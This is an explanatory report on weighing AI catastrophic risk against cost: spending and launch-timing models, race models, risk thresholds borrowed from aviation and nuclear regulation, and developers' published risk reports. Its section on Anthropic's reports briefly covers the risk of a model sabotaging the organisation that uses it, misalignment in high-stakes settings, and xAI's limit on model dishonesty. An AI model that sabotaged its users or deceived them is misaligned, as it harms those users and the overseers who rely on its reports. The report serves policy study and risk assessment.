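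If his other inputs stay the same, Jones's equation gives zero as the best amount to spend when the starting risk is below about 0.24% or when spending is only a fifth as effective as he assumes. When he drew the inputs at random ten million times, the best amount averaged 8.1% of national income but was zero in a third of the draws. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

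These results count only people alive today. Also counting an equal number of future people raises the 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They think democratic governments cannot rely on the argument from future generations, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

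At $10 million a life, saving 340 million Americans from certain death is worth $3.4 quadrillion. The fictional developer's six-month hold costs about $1 billion, including the lost lead, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing every American by just 1 in 3.4 million. A developer that accepts these values and takes extinction seriously would therefore find almost any delay that lowered the risk worthwhile. But the developer would itself bear only a tiny part of the loss, and no elicitation method can detect a difference in risk that small.

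### When people alive now should want superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers delay instead of spending. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Without it, they have about 40 more years to live on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

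(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. The 1,400 years drive this result. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. During each year of waiting, safety researchers can reduce the risk, but about one person in 40 dies. On these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than roughly 2.5% times the chance that a launch would succeed. If the risk starts at 50% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, the best time to launch is after about nine and a half years, when the risk is about 19%.

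Most of the delays Bostrom calculates are similarly short, unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting gains so little. He also accounts for discounting, better quality of life after a launch, and people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. A discount rate of 3% lengthens the wait in his basic model. He concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the poor, who gain more from extra consumption.

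Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study the finished system, then slows as they use up the easier ideas. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. The fictional option D, which holds a finished model for six months, is a pause of this kind. But if that speedup doesn't happen, a developer that rushed to finish the system will have given up safety research for nothing. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

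If developers can test the system, they should choose a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with risk *r* fails each test with probability *r*. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. But a few such tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Counting future generations

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive. In the forum version, Bostrom says that he had planned a second analysis aimed at protecting humanity's whole future, and that the best timeline depends on factors the paper leaves out. These caveats did not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* calls the paper's support for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

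In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the paper should have been clearer about its assumption about whose interests count, since so much depends on it. The reply was that governments usually count even fewer people, because they care little about foreigners. Another objection was that many living people want their children to have happy lives or the world not to end, and that a sum of their own life-years misses this. The reply was that the interests of existing people are one part of a more plausible moral view and deserve separate study.

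An older model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), shows how much the choice of standpoint matters. It compares the risk of launching with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The harm of waiting is then the small chance each year that humanity ends in some other way, rather than the much larger 2.5% of people who die each year. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

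| What a year of waiting costs | Best risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of living people die | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.1% chance that humanity ends another way | 1% | 39 years |

The two rows use the same forecast of AI risk and differ only in whose future they count. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational, even from humanity's standpoint. He adds that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger risks. Giving them better safety techniques may therefore not always lower the risk, because it could tempt them to launch sooner.

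### The original race model

*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, another forum reply, assumes that society can decide collectively about AI and calls this "a big if". In practice, a developer that waits may achieve nothing except letting a rival launch first. Most later work on this problem starts from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates.

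Each team in the model has a capability *c*, the speed at which it could develop the technology without precautions. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. All teams share a level of enmity, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

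Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a level of safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. If it wins that way, its payoff is just under *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile once *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without inviting a challenge. If the lead is smaller than the enmity, the risk of disaster is

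1 − *Δ*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 40%. An enmity of 1 raises it to 70%, and cutting the lead to 0.1 as well raises it to 90%. In this model, the leader can give up some of its lead to improve safety. A careful developer therefore has a reason to value its lead, but only if it will later make that trade.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. Every competitor suffers the same loss whoever causes it, so the loss appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying now and waiting, and cancels out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

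The cancellation holds only if the catastrophe is about as likely whether or not a given competitor takes part. A competitor whose system adds much of the total risk can lower everyone's risk, including its own, by stopping. With only a few frontier developers, this second case is probably more realistic, unless a rival would soon cause the same disaster.

### More firms and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contains the most developed model of AI firms. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom, but it delays the firm's AGI and reduces its chance of being first.

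If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, because more rivals could beat it. AGI then arrives sooner in expectation and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, they still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins".

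An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose four firms are racing to build AGI and a fifth is deciding whether to join. The first to succeed earns $100 billion if nothing goes wrong, but there is a 20% chance of doom, which each firm's owners would pay $1 trillion to avoid. Even for the winner, AGI has an expected value of 0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × $1 trillion, or −$120 billion. If the fifth firm stays out, it still faces the 20% risk, for an expected loss of $200 billion. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected loss is $184 billion, so joining is $16 billion better. All five firms would still be better off if nobody raced. But if the fifth firm's entry raised the chance of doom by more than about 1.6 percentage points, staying out would be better.

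Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI's expected arrival. It also lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic if the number of firms is below the critical number, but raises it if the number is above. Restricting computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely when there are few firms. According to the Harris School, Dziuda favours limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also reduce the risk by leading private firms to slow down.

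A firm can benefit from committing to go slower, as long as it can't quietly drop the commitment. Once its rivals believe that it will put more into safety, they face less pressure and slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules for the same reason, so a chief executive can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

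The effect of adding competitors depends on how the race works. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) found that additional competitors made the players less reckless. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors. All of them end up equally reckless, and the most reckless one determines which levels of recklessness are possible. The two models share an author, so their results probably differ because of the set-up rather than different beliefs about AI. A developer therefore can't assume that either result holds in its own market.

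A firm that waits to deploy can learn from a rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, each hoping that another will deploy first.

Supporters of racing often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that argument, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the comparison. Whether the comparison holds can depend on the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of two sides, mutual restraint 50, losing 0 and catastrophe −100. If the other side holds back, racing beats restraint only when the chance of catastrophe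 is below 25%. Above that, each side prefers to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. Each then needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but no punishment for racing.

### What rivals' responses do to the exchange rate

The fictional executives would pay $833 million to lower the risk by one percentage point. Competition need not change that preference, but it changes how much a point costs. In a hypothetical example, the executives choose between option B, the two-month delay, and releasing now. Two rivals each have a 2% risk of causing the same $50 billion of harm, and the executives care about that harm whoever causes it.

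| Rivals' response to the delay | Fall in total risk | Value at $833 million a point | Cost, including lost lead | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 points | $667 million | $283 million | $354 million |
| Each slows by a month and cuts its risk by 0.4 points | 1.6 points | $1,333 million | $217 million | $135 million |
| Each drops safeguards and adds 0.3 points | 0.2 points | $167 million | $283 million | $1,417 million |

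In the second row, the developer loses only one month of lead because its rivals also slow down. In the third, the rivals take the chance to get ahead. The delay is worthwhile unless the rivals together add more than about 0.46 points. So the executives can reach opposite decisions with the same exchange rate, depending on how they expect other companies to behave. They should state that forecast separately, because otherwise pessimism about rivals will look like placing a low value on safety.

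To use such a model, a developer would have to estimate its rivals' risk, although it often can't see their safeguards or unreleased systems. It would also need to know how rivals respond to a delay, which could depend on whether the delay is secret, announced or verifiable by an outsider. Finally, it would have to estimate how long its own lead is and what that lead will be worth later. RAND, a research organisation, describes one view in which early leads in AGI may fade as rivals imitate and invest, and another in which a leader may keep its advantage permanently. A month of lead is worth far more on the second view.

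None of these models uses measured values for the quantities that drive its results. Jones guesses how much risk each dollar removes, and Bostrom assumes a rate of progress for safety research. The race models show which direction a firm's choices push its rivals, but a developer can't use them to work out how many weeks a particular rival would wait, or whether the critical number of firms is three or ten.

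Rivals' responses are probably the easiest of these to study. The developer could ask its experts, "If we announce a two-month delay, how many weeks later than planned will each rival release its next model?" They could answer using the same private procedure as for the probability of an incident. Within months, the developer could compare their answers with the actual release dates, though a rival might also be late for unrelated reasons.

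## Limits fixed in advance

The fictional executives set their exchange rate when their model was finished and revenue was at stake. A developer that doubts its judgement in that situation can set a maximum acceptable risk beforehand and reject any option that exceeds it. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have done this for decades, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same.

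### Aircraft and nuclear plants

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they divide the objective by 100 to get the limit for each. Because the limit applies to each type of failure separately, an aircraft with 1,000 possible failures of this kind could meet it for every one and still crash once per million hours, ten times as often as intended.

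The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), doesn't rely on probabilities alone. It says that a single failure should not prevent a safe landing, and that engineers should assume further failures on the same flight unless they can show that the combination is "extremely improbable". This gives some protection against a bad estimate for any one part.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the three bands to a 1992 document on nuclear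 power. HSE later applied the approach to other industries, though not always with the same limits, because people accept some risks more readily than others.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes mainly from a court case about whether the National Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows. In practice, an operator may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance beyond this. Critics call the principle vague and say it makes companies too cautious.

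The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts a dollar value on each unit of radiation dose that a safety measure avoids. An analyst can derive this value by multiplying the value of a life by the chance that a unit of dose causes a death. For example, if a life is worth $10 million and one death results from every 2,000 units, avoiding each unit is worth $5,000. A $1 million filter is worth fitting if it avoids more than 200 units.

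Both rules contain an exchange rate between safety and money. The American rate is a price, while the British one is a multiple, because the operator must keep spending until the cost grossly exceeds the benefit. In the middle band, a British nuclear operator therefore weighs safety against money much as the fictional executives do, but gives safety more weight.

### How regulators choose the level

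Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in several industries set their limits in three main ways. Some considered the risks that people already accept, such as those of driving. Others compared their industry with a rival one, as US nuclear regulators did with coal, or copied a limit from elsewhere. Only a few, mainly in shipping, carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, perhaps because some copied others. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Dutch nuclear rules require such an accident to be 10,000 times less likely than one that kills ten people, although it is only 100 times as deadly.

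The shipping regulators worked out how much benefit to society aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

How strict a limit is also depends on which harms it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the sum of the old limits. If the fictional developer set a 1% limit for each of ten independent kinds of incident, its total risk could reach nearly 10%.

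A limit borrowed from another dangerous industry would rule out every option for the fictional release. At $10 million a life, a $50 billion incident is equivalent to 5,000 deaths. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for an accident that kills only 1,000 people, and option D's risk is 80 times that. Equating money with deaths is debatable, and the probabilities of AI incidents are much less certain than those of chemical spills. But a developer that adopts a 1% limit can't claim to be following the practice of other dangerous industries.

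### The case for and against limits on AI risk

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI developers had begun to publish capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. They had not published clear limits on risk. Capability thresholds are easier to check because testers can measure what a model can do. But ability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

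They give five reasons for having risk thresholds:

- A risk threshold concerns harm to society directly, so a developer is less likely to restrict harmless abilities or overlook dangerous ones.
- Different dangers can share a unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a developer divide its safety spending consistently.
- Estimates lead to a decision instead of sitting in a report that nobody acts on.
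- A developer that sets its limit before seeing the estimate can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- Developers remain free to find better or cheaper safeguards, and regulators don't lock in today's methods.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could divide its spending consistently without a limit fixed in advance, by using comparable estimates. Leaving the choice of safeguards open also makes regulation harder, because the regulator has to judge whether each company's risk estimate is sound.

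Their main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There is little data on past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about likely attackers.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has countless uses that its makers can't foresee and shouldn't have to answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that a limit could cover only certain harms, such as single large-scale events with no other company between the developer and the damage.

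A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could ask different people to estimate each step of an attack, which would make it harder for any one person to steer the result.

The last objection is that choosing the level requires difficult value judgements, such as how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be under uncertainty. The reply is that companies already make these judgements every time they release a model, without stating them.

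Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Until estimates improve, exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block a release. The company might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

The fictional case shows how a risk threshold can produce a capability threshold. Suppose the developer sets a limit of 1% a year. The expert's chain of steps includes a 40% chance that a capable criminal group gets access and tries an attack, and a 25% chance that it gets past option A's safeguards. The total risk stays within 1% only if the attack then succeeds no more than 10% of the time, because 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.01.

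The developer would ask its experts which test score corresponds to a 10% success rate, and that score would become the capability threshold for a model with A's safeguards. With D's stronger safeguards, which a group has only a 10% chance of beating, the developer could allow a success rate of up to 25%. It could then check later models with a test instead of assembling a new panel. But if many more criminals started trying, the threshold would be too lenient, and the developer couldn't tell this from the test scores.

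### What has changed since 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, most of them from an OECD network of AI policy experts. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey.

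| Statement | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies may downplay risks | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Between acceptable and unacceptable risk, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
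| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted limits on risk even though they doubted the estimates that those limits require. Their average answer was exactly zero when asked whether to avoid a strict rule that bars developers from releasing a model that exceeds the limit.

Participants were more enthusiastic about using risk thresholds in deployment decisions than about using them to set capability thresholds, the use Koessler and colleagues had recommended most strongly. Private-sector participants were close to neutral on that use (−0.08), while the others mildly agreed with it (0.70). The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a suitable tool at all, which may have suggested that they were. Schuett had also co-written the 2024 paper with Koessler.

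The experts mildly agreed that existing limits in other industries could help justify AI thresholds (0.61), but also that those limits might not apply to AI (0.82). An OECD blog post, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes a disagreement on this question at a meeting with nuclear and aviation specialists. Some participants argued that AI was too new and too general for precise limits. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began discussing limits for it.

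The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that its members' policies typically work in two stages. A capability threshold identifies models that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The developer then decides whether the risk left after adding safeguards is acceptable. A risk threshold would be most useful at this second stage, but the Forum says developers' estimates are still mostly qualitative. It also says that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public discussion, so its members have no agreed number yet.

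The European Union has since written limits into its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the code's rules on accepting risk. Developers compare their risk estimates with criteria they set beforehand, and must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full abilities, and attackers getting around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, stop the deployment or withdraw the model. A developer that decides to go ahead must explain why in a report.

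The Code doesn't set the acceptable level itself. It allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as ranges of probability and damage in euros. A developer can therefore comply without stating a probability, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether another company would rate the same "moderate" risk as "critical".

A safety margin can change a decision. If the fictional developer had a 1% limit and raised every risk estimate by a fifth as a margin, C's estimate would rise from 0.9% to 1.08%, which is over the limit. Only D would pass, at 0.96%, although it costs far more than C.

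Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin and apply their capability thresholds in different ways. Some would stop development or release if a model crossed a threshold, while others would add particular safeguards. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately, without saying how they would decide whether the total is acceptable. Some older industries allow a company to accept an increase in one risk if it reduces another by at least as much. It is unclear how an AI developer could apply that rule to risks such as cyberattacks and discrimination, which have no common unit.

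### A 1% limit on the fictional release

Somebody still has to compare safety with money to choose the level of a limit. At 0.5% no option would pass, and at 3% all of them would. At 1%, C and D pass, and C is still the better of the two, so the limit doesn't change the choice here.

It would make a difference if the developer had no way to vet customers and C were unavailable.

| Rule | Choice with C | Choice without C |
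|---|---|---|
| Weigh all options, counting $50 billion of harm | C | B |
| Weigh all options, counting only $10 billion | A | A |
| Apply the 1% limit, then weigh | C | D |

Without C, the developer must choose D over B to meet the limit. D costs $450 million more and gives up four months of lead, for a total of about $717 million at the executives' value of $67 million a month, and it removes 0.4 percentage points of risk. That is about $1.8 billion per point, more than twice the $833 million the executives were willing to pay. With C available, moving from B to C costs another $100 million but saves a month of lead, which comes to only about $110 million per point. So a limit implies an exchange rate that nobody chose and that depends on which options exist.

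The second row of the table provides a better argument for a limit. A company that counts only the $10 billion of harm it expects to bear itself would choose A, and a 1% limit would make it choose C instead. C is $207 million worse by the company's own accounting, but it lowers total expected harm by $550 million, at a cost of $317 million in money and lead. A company that cares only about its own losses has little reason to impose such a limit on itself or keep to it, so the argument supports limits that a regulator sets and enforces.

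Such a company also has a strong incentive to get A's estimate down to 1%, and it could do so without asking anyone to lie. If it left out the two most worried of the five experts, the median would fall from 2% to 1%, and A would pass.

Low estimates also help an option when the developer weighs everything, but small changes usually matter less. If somebody lowered B's estimate from 1.2% to 1.0%, its total cost would fall from $883 million to $783 million, still above C's $767 million. Under the limit, the same change would make B permitted instead of forbidden. Fixing the limit in advance prevents the developer from changing its mind about how much risk is acceptable, but it puts more pressure on the people who estimate the risk.

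A developer could also argue about the baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer limits on marginal risk for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. If three-quarters of the incidents would happen through a rival's model anyway, A's marginal risk is 0.5%, which falls below the 1% limit without extra safeguards. The developer should therefore set the baseline at the same time as the limit.

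A developer can also guard against changing its mind by fixing an exchange rate in advance. It could publish a price per percentage point of risk before it knows a particular model's results, much as the US nuclear regulator does for radiation. That would avoid the sudden change at 1%, although somebody would still have to judge what the price should be.

The British system combines the two approaches, and the developer could copy its structure without its numbers. It could reject any risk above 1% and then keep reducing the risk until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Moving from C to D would cost $683 million, including the lost lead, and prevent $50 million of expected harm. The developer could therefore stop at C unless it was willing to spend about 14 times the value of the harm prevented.

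## What developers publish in place of a number

If a developer announced in advance how much it would give up for each percentage point of lower risk, outsiders could compare its later decisions with that number. The large AI developers don't give such a number in their policies and risk reports, but address the trade-off in other ways.

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can check | What the reader still lacks |
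|---|---|---|
| A word such as "low" | Whether the word changes, and the reasons for it | The probability behind the word |
| A capability threshold | Test results and changes in wording | How much harm to expect above or below it |
| A statement that benefits exceed risks | The list of benefits | Whether a safer option would be better still |
| A comparison with rivals | Rivals' public models and policies | Rivals' unreleased models and actual safeguards |
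| A number for one side only | The assumptions and arithmetic | What a lower risk would cost, or what a delay would achieve |
| A claim that safety and speed don't conflict | Whether the developer ever gives up any lead | How much it would give up when they do conflict |

Anthropic's documents are the fullest example. Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers, the evidence and Anthropic's safeguards, then explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks.

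### Words on a scale

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February was the first under this policy. It has a rating in words for each of four dangers.

| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds up dangerous fields | Very low |
| Small groups use AI to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
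| Better-funded groups use AI to make new types | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report's summary gives no probabilities to go with these words. A reader can tell that Anthropic worries more about new weapons than known ones, but not whether it thinks new weapons are twice as likely to cause a catastrophe or fifty times as likely.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later update, Anthropic rated it very low "but higher than for" earlier models, so the risk could rise without leaving the category. In August 2026 the company raised the rating to "low" and renamed the risk misalignment in high-stakes settings.

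Anthropic said it raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it was less certain of them. Being less certain is a sound reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a developer's arguments support a risk of 0.1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the arguments are wrong and the risk is really 5%. The average risk is then about 0.6%, or about six times what the arguments support. If Anthropic had published numbers, it could have shown how much of the increase came from doubt about its own reasoning.

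The word also doesn't show disagreement. Anthropic asked its model Claude to review the draft and published the review. In it, Claude described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The fictional panel's five estimates for option A range from 0.5% to 10%, which makes this kind of disagreement easy to see.

The August report does contain a formula for misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum post, describes this as the most formal of the report's three threat models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary by a blogger who follows the industry closely, gives its structure. Anthropic divides misalignment into known problems, unknown ones that affect a model's behaviour widely, and unknown ones that appear only in particular situations. For each kind,

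risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic then argues for each term in words. For example, it considers unknown, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and the harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take these to mean a 0.1% chance that the problem exists and an 80% chance of preventing the harm, while another might take them to mean 5% and 55%. The second reader's estimate of the risk would be more than a hundred times the first's. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone could measure its terms. He also rejects the claim about mitigation, because a developer that has failed to notice widespread misalignment is unlikely to have prevented the harm.

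Ratings in words can still be useful when a developer corrects them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where outside contractors tested its models. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used a model to search the transcripts, and its staff read the most suspicious ones that hadn't come from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February report, so it now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. It also thinks it more likely that other gaps exist. Readers can judge these reasons, but they can't tell whether one step on the scale is the right change for such a mistake.

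When a developer describes a risk in words, the supporting evidence matters as much as the wording. The February Risk Report's "very low" rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which METR found inadequate for that conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August report.

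### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is easier to check than a word, but the developer also writes the threshold and can rewrite it. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered AI able to "significantly help" groups such as moderately funded teams with expert support, if the weapons could do far more damage than Covid-19 did.

By July the threshold covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model now has to be more capable to meet the threshold, but the weapons need only be capable of harm comparable to Covid-19, which is less than before. Anthropic says in its list of changes that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

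The change in wording may have affected whether Anthropic's models met the threshold. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic said its models might give significant help to relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold. Under the April wording, the main question would have been whether the models gave significant help, though they would still have had to help with weapons far worse than Covid-19.

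Mowshowitz considers the shortage of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but would like them to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

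Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number. The company will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind new models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold instead.

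In April, Anthropic took the "normal" rate of progress to be the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI. If that rate had fallen by half because researchers were running out of ideas, and AI had made up the difference, progress would have looked steady but counted as twice the normal rate. Since July, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI made a significant contribution, so this case no longer counts. Anthropic added this condition because it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and it does not consider steady progress strong evidence of that. A reader who worries about how much research depends on AI might prefer the earlier version.

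Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, writing about its unreleased Model 2, said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

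Other developers' policies also rely on thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical" and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not give an acceptable probability of that harm. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Readers can check that OpenAI acted on the threshold, but not how likely it thought an attack was.

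Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta stops developing a model if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and the company cannot reduce the risk. Meta does not release a model that would significantly help with such an attack. "Uniquely" depends on a comparison with other tools, so the same ability might count as critical this year but not next year, after rivals have released similar models.

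xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) comes closest to a numerical limit. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider with the same questions could check both figures, which is a real advantage over "low". But they measure behaviour on a test, not harm. If a model answered 1 in 20 such requests and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and what they could do with it.

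### Numbers for one side of the trade-off

For new biological weapons, Anthropic's August report has actual probabilities. Mowshowitz gives its ranges for three steps, which multiply as follows.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group tries to develop the weapon | 1% | 10% |
| An attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19 | 1% | 10% |
| If so, someone uses or accidentally releases it within a decade | 5% | 20% |
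| Product for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

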